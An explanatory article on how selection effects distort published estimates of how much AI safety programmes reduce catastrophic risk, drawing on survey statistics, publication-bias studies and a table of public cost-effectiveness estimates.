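# Which AI Risk-Reduction Estimates Get Written, Published and Circulated

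## Risk-reduction estimates and the stages at which they are selected

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The field of AI safety tries to make this less likely through programmes such as technical research, fellowships for newcomers and work on regulation. People who fund or run these programmes rely on two kinds of number. A *risk estimate* is a probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. A *risk-reduction estimate* is the amount by which a programme lowers that probability, or increases a proxy such as the number of new researchers, usually per dollar.

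Nobody sees every estimate that exists or could have been made. Some programmes never get an estimate, some results stay in private documents, and surveys about AI risk record only the views of people who answer. A *selection effect* is a distortion that occurs when the chance of seeing a number depends on the number itself. If high estimates are more likely to be published than low ones, the average published estimate will be too high.

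### What goes into the number

The simplest model of a risk-reduction estimate has three inputs:

risk reduction per dollar = (probability of catastrophe × fraction of that risk removed) ÷ cost

Suppose a programme costs $1 million and removes 0.01% of the risk. It would lower a 25% risk by 0.0025 percentage points but a 5% risk by only 0.0005 percentage points, so the same money would buy a fifth as much risk reduction.

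Published risk estimates differ by much more than a factor of five. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a worked calculation by a first-year university student, collects several of them. In one forecasting tournament, people with strong records on real-world questions put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and domain experts put it at 3%. In 2022 Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. A catastrophe is not quite the same event as extinction, which makes these figures harder to compare. The most familiar survey figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gathered predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median answer on existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

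The choice of risk figure affects how much spending a model recommends. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk. In that model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of how strongly the risk responds to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of the lives at stake. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP if the baseline risk is 1%, and 8.3% if it is 0.5%.

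The fraction of risk removed is harder to estimate. It depends on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the programme. A fellowship adds little if it trains someone who would have joined the field anyway. For this reason, the student's calculation counts only 30% of a new researcher's output, a figure its author describes as a judgement call. The calculation also assumes that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5%. That figure comes from a commenter's suggestion on an internet forum, and the author found no empirical measurement to replace it.

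Fuller models allow for failure and for harm. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, describes a project with four quantities:

- the chance that it has any effect on the risk
- the chance that the effect, if there is one, is good
- the size of a bad effect relative to a good one
- the number of basis points of risk that a success removes per $1 billion (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points)

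The expected reduction is the chance of any effect, multiplied by the probability-weighted good minus the probability-weighted harm. Two of the organisation's scenarios differ only in the chance that the effect, if there is one, is good. Raising that chance from 55% to 90% doubles the expected reduction from 0.8 to 1.6 basis points per $1 billion. The difference matters to a donor because, in the same analysis, a project needed to remove about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as buying anti-malaria bed nets.

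Some writers use a smaller unit, the microdoom. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines it as a one-in-a-million probability of existential risk and estimates that one additional career averts 49 microdooms, assuming AI risk exceeds 20%. Basis points and microdooms both measure absolute reductions, so a reader who takes them for fractions of the existing risk will get a very different answer.

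### Errors inside one estimate

Absolute and relative reductions are easy to confuse. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a rough calculation from 2026, takes as its low case "a 1% chance of a 1% decrease in the final risk". It multiplies 83 billion years of life by 0.01 twice to get 8.3 million years saved, without including the probability of catastrophe. If the 1% decrease is relative, this is correct only if catastrophe is otherwise certain; with a 5% risk, the answer should be about 415,000 years. If the decrease is one percentage point, the low case works, but the middle case then has a 50% chance of removing five percentage points, which would eliminate a 5% risk entirely.

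The student's calculation contained a plainer mistake, which was to use a risk of 0.75% and attribute it to Samotsvety. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that the real figure was 25%. The author added a correction but could not say where 0.75% had come from. The headline result was that a new safety researcher does as much good as $5.1 million a year in donations to highly effective global health charities. The mistake made safety work look *less* valuable, because the result scales roughly in proportion to the risk. Using 25% would multiply the result by about 33, to something like $170 million a year.

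Someone who knew the source could find that error by reading the page, but reading the page would not reveal selection, because the evidence for it lies in the missing estimates. A reader could check every published calculation, find each one sound, and still get the wrong picture of the field.

### From programme to public number

An estimate has to pass through four stages before it can influence a funder who did not help make it. First, someone decides that a programme is worth modelling. Someone then has to finish the calculation, which may stall for lack of data or time. The people who hold the result decide whether to publish it. Finally, other writers repeat some published figures and ignore the rest.

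The *publication probability* is the chance that a completed estimate becomes public. The *file drawer* is the set of completed results that stay unpublished, especially unfavourable ones. In a *commissioned evaluation*, the organisation being evaluated has requested or paid for the work, so a party with an interest in the answer may influence several of these decisions.

Surveys have similar stages. The organisers invite people from a list, called the *sampling frame*, and anyone missing from it has no chance to answer. The *response rate* is the share of those invited who reply, and *non-response bias* is the error that results when people who do not reply differ from those who do. The organisers then release all the answers or only some, such as those from respondents who agree to publication.

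Small biases at each stage compound, because an estimate's chance of reaching the public is the product of its chances of passing each stage. If favourable estimates pass each of three stages 80% of the time and unfavourable ones 60% of the time, 51% of the favourable estimates pass all three, compared with 22% of the unfavourable ones. This gap can arise even though no single stage looks badly skewed.

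### The covariance identity

One formula gives the size of the distortion, for programmes and for surveys alike. Let y be a programme's estimate and p the chance that the public sees it. Across all programmes, the expected number of visible estimates is the sum of p, and the expected total of their scores is the sum of p × y. Dividing the total by the number gives the published mean:

published mean = mean(p × y) ÷ mean(p)

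Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. By definition, Cov(p, y) = mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y). Solving this for mean(p × y) and substituting gives

published mean = true mean + Cov(p, y) ÷ mean(p)

With only a few estimates, chance will move the published average around this value, so the identity holds approximately in any single case. The "true mean" is the average of all estimates, seen and unseen, and may differ from what the programmes actually achieve.

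The survey version is standard in statistics. In *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity*, Bethlehem (2012) obtains the same expression for the bias, with y as a person's answer and p as the chance that they respond. The expression applies both to a random sample in which some people fail to reply and to a web questionnaire that anyone may fill in.

Suppose half of 100 programmes score 1 and half score 3, so the true mean is 2.0. If evaluators publish 20% of the low scores and 80% of the high ones, the public sees 10 scores of 1 and 40 scores of 3. Their mean is 130/50 = 2.6, which is 0.6 above the true mean. The formula gives the same distortion. The average of p is 0.5 and the average of p × y is 1.3, so the covariance is 1.3 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 0.3. Dividing this by the average of p gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

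Citation can raise the average further. If other writers cite each high score three times as often as each low one, the average across citations is about 2.85.

The distortion vanishes if every estimate has the same chance of being seen, however small, or if the chance varies for reasons unrelated to the score, such as some evaluators writing slowly. The share of estimates published is by itself a poor guide to the size of the distortion. If 10% of the low scores and 40% of the high ones are published, half as many as before, the public mean is still 2.6. The same holds in survey research, where the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between non-response rates and measured bias.

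A low share does raise the maximum possible bias. Bethlehem's formula for this maximum is the standard deviation of y multiplied by the square root of (1 ÷ mean(p) − 1). When 60% of people respond, the bias cannot exceed about 0.8 standard deviations. For a Dutch web survey that drew 170,000 volunteers from 12.8 million adults, the limit was 8.6 standard deviations. By the same formula, if one risk-reduction estimate in ten became public, the limit would be three standard deviations.

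The identity does not include the number of estimates, so a larger set selected in the same way is no closer to the truth on average. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, describes the 2005 online vote for a Dutch book prize. Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper campaigned for a new Bible translation that was not among the nominees. More than 90,000 people took part, and 72% of them chose it.

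Programmes that nobody models have a p of zero, but they still count towards the true mean, with y as the estimate that a calculation would have produced. The survey equivalent is people without internet access, which Bethlehem treats as a special case. The bias equals the share of the population left out, times the difference between the average of those covered and the average of those left out. If evaluators model a quarter of programmes, and the modelled ones average 3 where the others would average 1, the public mean is too high by 0.75 × 2, or 1.5.

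### A test on real trials

Checking the identity against real data requires knowing about the unpublished results, which is possible for some drug trials. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to win approval, so outsiders can trace trials that never reached a journal. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) uses these records to follow 105 antidepressant trials. The FDA considered 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the others.

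If a positive trial is scored as 1 and any other as 0, the true mean is 0.505, the average chance of publication is 0.733 and the covariance is 0.125. The identity then gives a published mean of 0.505 + 0.125 ÷ 0.733, or about 0.68, which matches the 52 positive trials among the 77 published. Selection alone raised the share of positive trials from about half to about two-thirds.

Ten of the published negative trials also looked positive in print because their reports left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped primary and secondary ones, which brought the apparent success rate to 81%. Other researchers then cited positive trials about three times as often as negative ones.

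AI safety has no comparable register of every estimate begun, so the identity is more useful for explaining how a distortion arises than for removing it. Flygare and Hedlin's *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias* makes the same point about surveys, where the covariance is hard to estimate because the non-respondents' answers are missing.

### Honest estimates, misleading set

The 2.6 example doesn't require anyone to cheat. An evaluator may hold back a low score because the data were thin or the programme has since closed. But the example fits two quite different situations, and a funder should care which one applies.

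In one case, the programmes really do differ and every score is correct. A funder who backs a programme with a published score of 3 therefore gets the estimated benefit. Only the average is misleading, because a funder could wrongly assume from it that a similar programme with no published estimate is worth 2.6.

In the other case, every programme is worth 2, and each honest calculation is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. Half of the estimates again come out at 1 and half at 3, and the same publication rates again give a published average of 2.6. Now every published 3 is too high, although no evaluator favoured high or low estimates, and the average is too high because the 3s were published more often. Some of this seems hard to avoid, given how much of a risk-reduction estimate rests on judgement.

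The 30% inflation in the example would be enough to change a decision. In the Rethink Priorities analysis, a project that reduced risk by 1.5 basis points per $1 billion was ten times as good as bed nets. An average of 1.2 basis points falls short of that, but inflating it by 30% gives 1.56.

Distortions in surveys and in programme estimates can also compound, because programme estimates often take their probability of catastrophe from a survey. If selection among respondents raises the risk estimate by 30%, and selection among programmes raises the average fraction of risk removed by 30%, the published risk reduction is 69% too high. If all AI safety programmes use the same risk figure, the survey error scales their estimates equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, but it still distorts comparisons with causes outside AI, such as malaria prevention, whose estimates do not use that figure.

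## Which AI safety programmes get an estimate at all

Few people estimate how much AI safety programmes reduce risk. In global health, the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes detailed models of what a donation achieves. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who compare ways of doing good, whether anything similar existed for AI safety. He wanted figures of the form "$10 million to this group cuts extinction risk by so much". Michael Dickens, who builds models of charities, answered that there was no such evaluator and that nobody had tried to produce even rough figures. He corrected himself after other users reminded him of an attempt from 2021.

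A search of forum threads, research organisations' websites and the sources cited in published models found thirteen public estimates from 2009 to 2026, only four of which concern a named programme.

### Why few people attempt the calculation

Dickens's first reason was that nobody can model an AI safety group with GiveWell's rigour. His second was that the author of a rough model has to make up several inputs, which readers will dispute, and different inputs give a radically different answer. He still thinks people should write more rough models, and he offered to build them on commission. He linked a sample that compared a benchmark for AI models' treatment of animals with ordinary animal advocacy. Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the benchmark had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed.

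Claire Zabel, who then worked on AI safety at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, added that estimates in this field go out of date. A research area can fall out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on studies that ran for longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. Zabel also thought fewer small and medium-sized donors would act on the results, and that any comparison with global health depends on hard philosophical questions, such as how much weight to give future people.

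The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda thought the project was doomed if it ignored those disagreements. He suggested conditional estimates instead, of what an extra million dollars would achieve under a stated set of assumptions.

Two years earlier, in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Eevee (2023) asked a similar question about charities that aim to improve the far future, and some of the answers were more practical. Ozzie Gooen pointed out that a handful of funders supply most of the money, whereas GiveWell serves many small donors. People with the skill to evaluate such groups also tend to prefer making grants or working in the field directly. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviewed AI alignment charities every year until 2021, said the reviews were a huge amount of somewhat painful work and never knew how many people they helped. Joel Becker had taken early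 steps towards an evaluator, but funders showed too little interest.

Users in the same thread disagreed about whether the calculation is worth doing. CEvans argued that work on extinction risk has no feedback loops, so an evaluator cannot learn whether an estimate was right. Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of pandemics, answered that projects have intermediate steps that people can test, such as how well a method spots a known virus. CEvans accepted this but replied that estimating the change in extinction risk from such a step still takes a chain of guesses.

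Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, made two estimates on the spot to show that guesses can still be useful. For a project to pass a law on training frontier AI models, he multiplied a 4% chance of success by a one-percentage-point cut in the risk, which gives 400 microdooms. For a year of research by the average scholar at MATS, a training programme, he assumed that 3,000 person-years of work had solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it was half of what humanity needed. This gives about 1.6 microdooms. Larsen called both estimates terrible, but thought that spending ten hours on each would narrow the uncertainty considerably. CEvans doubted that more time would help this much, partly because "half of what is needed" has no clear meaning, and worried that a final figure would mislead donors who could not judge the inputs.

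The work of making an estimate would not bias the published average if it put modellers off every programme equally. But Zabel's point about speed applies more to political work than to a course that runs every year, and missing feedback also affects some kinds of programme more than others. A programme with no public estimate may still have a private one, since Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, uses cost-effectiveness figures in its own work.

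### Comparisons with other causes

Several of the estimates compare AI safety as a whole with another cause, so the modeller doesn't have to judge any one organisation. The Global Priorities Project, a research group that proposed a model of what extra AI safety funding achieves, put a simple calculator online in 2015. Users supplied their own figures for the risk, the size of the field and the effect of doubling the field. One user complained that these inputs were as confusing as the original question.

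*A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2016) began with a prior, meaning a distribution for how effective charities of each type usually are. The model's estimates moved further from the prior when the evidence was more robust. The raw estimate for AI safety research was about a hundred times that for animal advocacy but much less certain, so the model lowered it more. AI safety ended up at 10,000 times the direct effect of giving cash to poor households, and animal advocacy at 20,000 times. When Dickens gave every cause the same low prior, the AI safety figure fell to 119 times.

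In 2017 a group of volunteers in Oxford tried to find the best use for £10,000 and publish all their reasoning. Its leaders, Sittler and Jacob L, write in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* that the team had planned to shortlist the charities with the highest expected impact. Then four of its nine members dropped out. The two leaders picked four charities themselves, based partly on hunches about impact and partly on how intellectually valuable each would be to model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does basic research on AI alignment, was one of the four and so got a model. The money went to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity.

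Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) later reused the MIRI model in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, which compares AI safety with research on foods that need little sunlight and could feed people after a nuclear war. They based the AI half of their calculation on the Oxford model and on work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, and called it the only credible public model of its kind. On average, its inputs imply that doubling all safety work would avert 3% of bad outcomes, and that the field would have 500 researchers when dangerous systems arrived. Dividing 3% by 500 gives an average researcher's contribution. The model multiplies this by 1.4, because the first extra researcher achieves more than the last, and by 2.3, because newcomers bring in others. One more researcher therefore removes about 0.02% of the AI risk, over a career costing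 $6 million.

One set of inputs gave a 98% chance that the next dollar does more good in resilient foods than in AI safety, and an 84% chance that the hundred-millionth dollar does. A second set, chosen by Sandberg, gave 99% and 93%. The authors disclosed that they work on resilient foods, though two of the four had also published on AI safety. Some of the inputs for resilient foods came from a survey sent to 32 researchers. A quarter of them replied, including two of the authors.

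The result depends partly on how much funding each cause had already received, because the model assumes diminishing returns and compares a field that had received less than $1 million with AI safety after $3 billion. This is clearer in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, where Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that spending about $40 million on preparation for a collapse of industry is more cost-effective than AI safety at 50% to 88%, but still conclude that AI safety is more important overall and should get more money in total.

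### An attempt to score organisations one by one

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, made the 2021 attempt that Dickens had forgotten. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) listed the questions one would have to answer to quantify each group's impact, then tried to answer them. He did not produce figures that could rank the groups. Ranking them would have required resolving the remaining uncertainties for each one and converting every group's impact into a common unit.

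Such work can stall when information is missing. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had produced a lot of testimony to Congress. Sempere found it thoughtful but could not tell whether it had changed any policy. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the group behind the resilient foods research, did not answer his questions about its budget and staff numbers. Sempere also reported significant mistakes in his own earlier evaluations, on 2 of 24 grants in one and at least 3 of 10 forum posts in another.

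Sempere reran an earlier version of the Alliance's model comparing resilient foods with AI safety. The model had originally given about 95% confidence that the next dollar would do more good in resilient foods. With his inputs, the figure was about 50%.

To keep the project manageable, he mostly left out the groups that Larks already covered in the annual alignment reviews. Those reviews gave no concrete measures of impact, so the organisations closest to AI safety mostly got no quantitative estimate from either reviewer.

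### The Center for AI Safety's models

The most detailed public models of AI safety programmes date from 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and tries to bring more people into the field, commissioned them to help it choose between programmes. The models use a unit called the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which is 2,000 hours of work done today by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI models hard to fool with doctored inputs). The centre chose QARYs over units of extinction risk because people can fairly soon collect data on how many researchers a programme reaches and what they work on.

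Other kinds of work count for more or less than one. A professor's hour counts as ten scientist hours, and an engineer's or doctoral student's as a tenth of one. For each participant the model calculates

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × total over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

It estimates QARYs with and without the programme and divides the difference by the cost. In the centre's simplest example, $100,000 reaches 100 researchers, and the relevance of each one's work rises by 0.01 for 60 years. That is 0.6 QARYs per researcher and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million.

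The Center for AI Safety modelled real programmes, including a summer fellowship for high-school students (Atlas), an undergraduate course in machine learning safety (MLSS), and three activities linked to major machine learning conferences. For comparison, it also modelled paying a talented scientist for one year, or a talented doctoral student for five, to study trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model.

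| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| *Baseline: doctoral student* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Baseline: scientist* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
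| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social's score is about 6,000 times the fellowship's. The event cost about $15 a head, many of the guests were professors, and under the model's assumptions, attending shifts a person's research very slightly towards the centre's preferred topics for years afterwards. Across roughly 350 people, that adds up to 150 research years. The centre warned that socials do not scale up well, and recommended tracking what participants work on before and after such events. Without that data, it is hard to give the 29,000 figure much weight.

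The time discount lowers Atlas's score the most. The centre treats research a year from now as 20% less valuable than research today, so it counts one year of work now as equal to about six years of work done eight years from now. Adjusting for this, for changes in productivity and for people leaving AI cuts Atlas's score from 340 to 4.7, a factor of about 72, and cuts the scores of the conference activities by a factor of about 14. Someone who thinks later research will be more useful, because it can study more advanced systems, would rank the programmes differently.

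The estimates also depend heavily on judgements of relevance. The centre counted trojans research as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. When it modelled an imaginary prize with $15,000 less in prize money, on a topic it rated a hundred times as relevant, the score rose from 390 to 9,900.

The inputs came from surveys of people who run such programmes and from the centre's own staff. Most were quick first guesses, later adjusted for consistency. The modellers did not discuss the Atlas values with Atlas's main organisers.

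The centre also had a stake in several of the programmes. It had run MLSS, it gave awards at the conference workshop, and it described workshops and prizes as part of its portfolio. It published a score that placed MLSS second from last, though the rest of the ranking might look like favouritism, since the conference activities came first and Atlas, an outside programme, came last. The centre had already replaced MLSS with a course that it expected to be more cost-effective, so the low score did it little harm.

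### The public estimates

The table below lists the thirteen estimates, including three not yet mentioned. In 2009, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) estimated the number of lives saved per dollar. AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for newcomers, commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Arb Research. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund, a funding platform, compared YouTube channels about AI safety.

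The table probably misses some work, especially work from 2024 onwards and work in spreadsheets or comments that few people link to. It leaves out calculators and evaluations that ended without a number. "Ahead" means that AI safety, or the programme, beat whatever the author compared it with.

| Date | Author | Tie to the programme | Unit | Result | Ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Salamon | Staff of an AI safety group | Lives saved per dollar | About 8 | Yes, since health charities spend thousands of dollars per life |
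| 2016 | Dickens | Donor deciding where to give | Multiple of cash transfers' direct effect | 10,000 | Of cash, but not of animal advocacy |
| 2017 | Sittler and Jacob L | Volunteers with £10,000 to give | Wellbeing-adjusted life years | MIRI lost to 80,000 Hours | No |
| 2021 | Denkenberger and colleagues | Work on the rival cause | Chance that preparing for industrial collapse is better | 50% to 88% | No |
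| 2022 | Denkenberger and colleagues | Work on the rival cause | Chance that resilient foods are better | 84% to 99% | No |
| 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Ran or supported several programmes | QARYs per $1 million | 4.7 to 29,000 | Four of seven beat both baselines |
| 2023 | Larsen, answering Eevee | Fund manager | Microdooms | 400 for a law, 1.6 for a research year | No comparison |
| 2023 | *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | No single programme | Microdooms per career | 49 | No comparison |
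| 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Hypothetical project | Basis points per $1 billion | 0.8 to 1.6 | Yes, of bed nets |
| 2024 | Arb Research | Commissioned by the camp | Cost per new researcher | Up to about $30,000 | No comparison |
| 2025 | Abramovitch and Chen | Funding platform | Viewing minutes per dollar | Varies by channel | Ranks channels only |
| 2026 | *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* | No single programme | Equivalent yearly donation to health charities | $5.1 million, before correction | Yes |
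| 2026 | *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* | No single programme | Years of life | 8.3 million in the low case | No comparison |

AI safety loses outright in three of the thirteen estimates and comes second to animal advocacy in a fourth, but those four compare whole causes, or charities from different causes. A donor can find almost no public estimates showing which AI safety programmes are poor value, apart from the centre's scores for Atlas and its own discontinued course. None of the thirteen shows a programme doing net harm, which would be hard to show by counting viewing minutes.

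### Do countable outputs attract models?

A plausible explanation for the pattern is that modellers choose programmes with something they can count. Three of the four estimates of named programmes fit this explanation. The Center for AI Safety started from the number of participants, Arb from the number of new researchers, and Abramovitch and Chen from the number of minutes watched. The centre acknowledged that its unit gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. Sempere's trouble with congressional testimony also fits this explanation.

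Basic research only partly fits this claim. Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite strong reservations about its research, and wrote that it and others had found the institute's work challenging to assess. Yet MIRI is the only research group named in the table. Modellers avoid assessing the work itself by counting researchers and assuming that each removes some fraction of the risk, an approach also used in the resilient foods comparison and the career estimates. This gives a value for research in general but doesn't show whether any particular idea is promising. The centre's relevance weights do distinguish between topics, but they are its own opinions.

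The only estimate for lobbying is in Larsen's forum comment, which shows that such an estimate can be made. Taken at face value, it makes his law worth 250 years of research, so the law would be the worse buy only if it cost more than that much research. But Larsen noted that a badly drafted law could do harm, and that its effect might be minus five percentage points instead of plus one. At the same 4% chance of passing, that would be minus 2,000 microdooms. Leaving out policy work could therefore make the published average too low or too high, and nobody has good enough figures to say which.

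### Selection among arguments

Selection may also affect the probability of catastrophe used in these models. In 2023 Sempere wrote that he was uneasy with very high risk estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He argued that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into arguments against. His own estimate was around 10%.

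A colleague in his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so a fair-minded reader of the literature will find the defenders better prepared, whether or not they are right. Similarly, a machine learning engineer who thinks the danger is negligible will usually work on something else, and their objections, if anyone asks for them, will seem weak next to arguments that others have refined for a decade.

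One commenter replied that plenty of people had looked for counterarguments, though less deeply, and that the debate was already quite old. A ten-to-one imbalance matters a lot when people are looking for the tenth argument, but much less when they are looking for the thousandth. The same commenter thought social pressure outside the community pushed harder the other way, towards dismissing the risk as science fiction. Another commenter already allowed for the problem and, despite finding the arguments persuasive, ended up near 5%, partly because of worries like Sempere's.

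The point about the thousandth argument is a good answer for a reader who weighs the arguments personally. It helps less with a model that takes its risk figure from people who have stayed in the field. Programme estimates may be selected in a similar way, since someone who thinks a fellowship is pointless has little reason to spend weeks modelling it. In the table, every estimate that ranks AI safety below another cause came either from donors who had not yet decided where to give or from researchers who worked on the other cause.

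## Why unfavourable estimates stay private

A donor may find almost no unfavourable estimates of AI safety programmes because most programmes are good, or because people have shown their unfavourable estimates only to colleagues. Social scientists have studied the same problem in their own journals for decades, and in a few cases they know exactly which results are missing.

### The file drawer

The term "file drawer problem" comes from psychology. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. So if a hundred teams look for an effect that does not exist, about five will seem to find it. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes an extreme case in which journals print those five studies and the other 95 stay in the researchers' file drawers.

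Rosenthal could not count unpublished studies, so he calculated how many it would take to overturn a published conclusion. That number can be large when dozens of studies agree. But an AI safety programme with a public estimate usually has only one, so a single unpublished contrary estimate could cancel it out.

As with the antidepressant trials, measuring the file drawer requires a full list of studies. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits used the records of TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Proposals must pass peer review first, so poor quality alone would not explain why some experiments went unpublished. The team traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, partly by emailing the researchers behind more than 100 studies they could not find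 online. They called a result "strong" if the data supported all or most of the hypotheses, and "null" if the data supported few or none.

| Result | Share of all experiments | Chance of publication | Share of published experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41% | about 60% | about 52% |
| Mixed | 37% | about 50% | about 39% |
| Null | 22% | about 20% | about 9% |

The last column follows from the other two. Selection made strong results look somewhat more common than they were and cut the null results' share by more than half. People who rely on the journals would therefore be a little too optimistic about what usually works and would learn very little about what fails.

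Null results stayed unpublished mainly because researchers didn't write them up, rather than because journal editors rejected them. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, compared with roughly 5% of the strong ones. Among the results that were written up, journals published about 57% of the null ones and 63% of the strong ones, a gap too small to count as evidence of bias.

Franco and colleagues also received detailed explanations from 26 researchers who had found null results and written no paper. Fifteen thought a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

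Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, studied later TESS projects, from a period when many social scientists were campaigning for more open research. They found that researchers still tended to leave insignificant results unwritten, but substantially less than in the previous decade. Published null results remain rare elsewhere. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. We can't calculate from this figure how likely a null result is to be published, because nobody knows how many null results political scientists obtained.

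AI safety estimates mostly appear on forums and on organisations' own websites, where no editor can reject them, so the most common excuse in the TESS study does not apply. If an estimate is missing, the people who hold it either chose not to release it or never got round to it.

### What funders keep and what they publish

Funders are the most likely to hold private estimates, since they have to compare programmes before paying for them. In September 2025, in the forum thread that Trazzi started, Austin Chen of Manifund guessed that Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and Longview had little incentive to publish their analyses rather than just show them to their own donors. He thought both would get funded either way, and that publishing would expose them to criticism. He added that people in such a tight-knit field share opinions by word of mouth, and that it takes a thick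 skin to criticise its members in public.

Chen works at another funder, and this account of the motive is conjecture, but Longview does have private analyses. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* explains that the organisation recommends a grant only if at least two of its staff regard the opportunity as exceptional. The donor then receives a written report, which includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of what it will achieve. These predictions are close to the estimates that Trazzi was asking for, but the public cannot read them.

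*Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) assessed Longview's public fund for Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors. Townsend got partial or full access to the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations, and saw some private material on all of the public fund's grants. The documents written for donors generally contained fewer considerations than Longview's staff had weighed internally, and the public sees even less than donors do.

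This private material is mostly favourable. Longview writes donor reports for grants that it wants somebody to make, and Townsend was generally impressed by the ones he saw. He came across only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and that then went unfunded, so he could say little about how it rules projects out. He also disclosed that Giving What We Can had started the fund and still ran its communications when the evaluation began. If Longview published all its donor reports, the public might see many more good scores but hardly any bad ones.

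The public will soon be able to follow a smaller share of Longview's work. Its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, published an annual report on the $1.5 million it received in 2025, when Longview directed over $50 million in total. In 2026 Longview decided to close the fund, because running it well took sustained attention and the organisation's strength lies in advising major donors. Longview plans one last grant report.

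Coefficient Giving publishes more, though less than it used to. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds has a database of the vast majority of its grants. From 2012 until mid-2025, most grants also had their own page with a brief summary of the grantee's work. The policy does not commit Coefficient Giving to publishing cost-effectiveness estimates or its reasons for rejecting applicants.

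A funder's list of grants includes only programmes that somebody there thought worth the money. It leaves out those the funder considered and refused, so it is not a representative survey of the field. Refusals would be hard to interpret even if they were listed, because funders also turn down good projects when they lack staff time or when a project does not suit the donors they advise.

EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, has changed how much it publishes about its grants more than once. Managers of its Long-Term Future Fund used to write public reports explaining each grant. These took a lot of time, and EA Funds later launched a database that lists each grant's recipient, amount and a short project summary. The fund closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, describes itself as transparent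 by default and has promised quarterly reports with totals by cause and grant size, some assessment of impact, and sample write-ups of what it funded and why. Grants that need privacy will count towards the totals but won't appear in the database. The first report is due by the end of 2026, and the plan does not mention write-ups of rejected applications.

Publishing the reasoning for every grant is possible, at least on a small scale. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* covers 331 grants worth $5.1 million, chosen by 22 people using budgets from Manifund, and includes the reasons for each, but these only explain why grants were approved. When another user asked Chen in April 2026 whether Manifund had published the cost-effectiveness work it was considering, he pointed to the comparison of YouTube channels and said that nothing else was in preparation.

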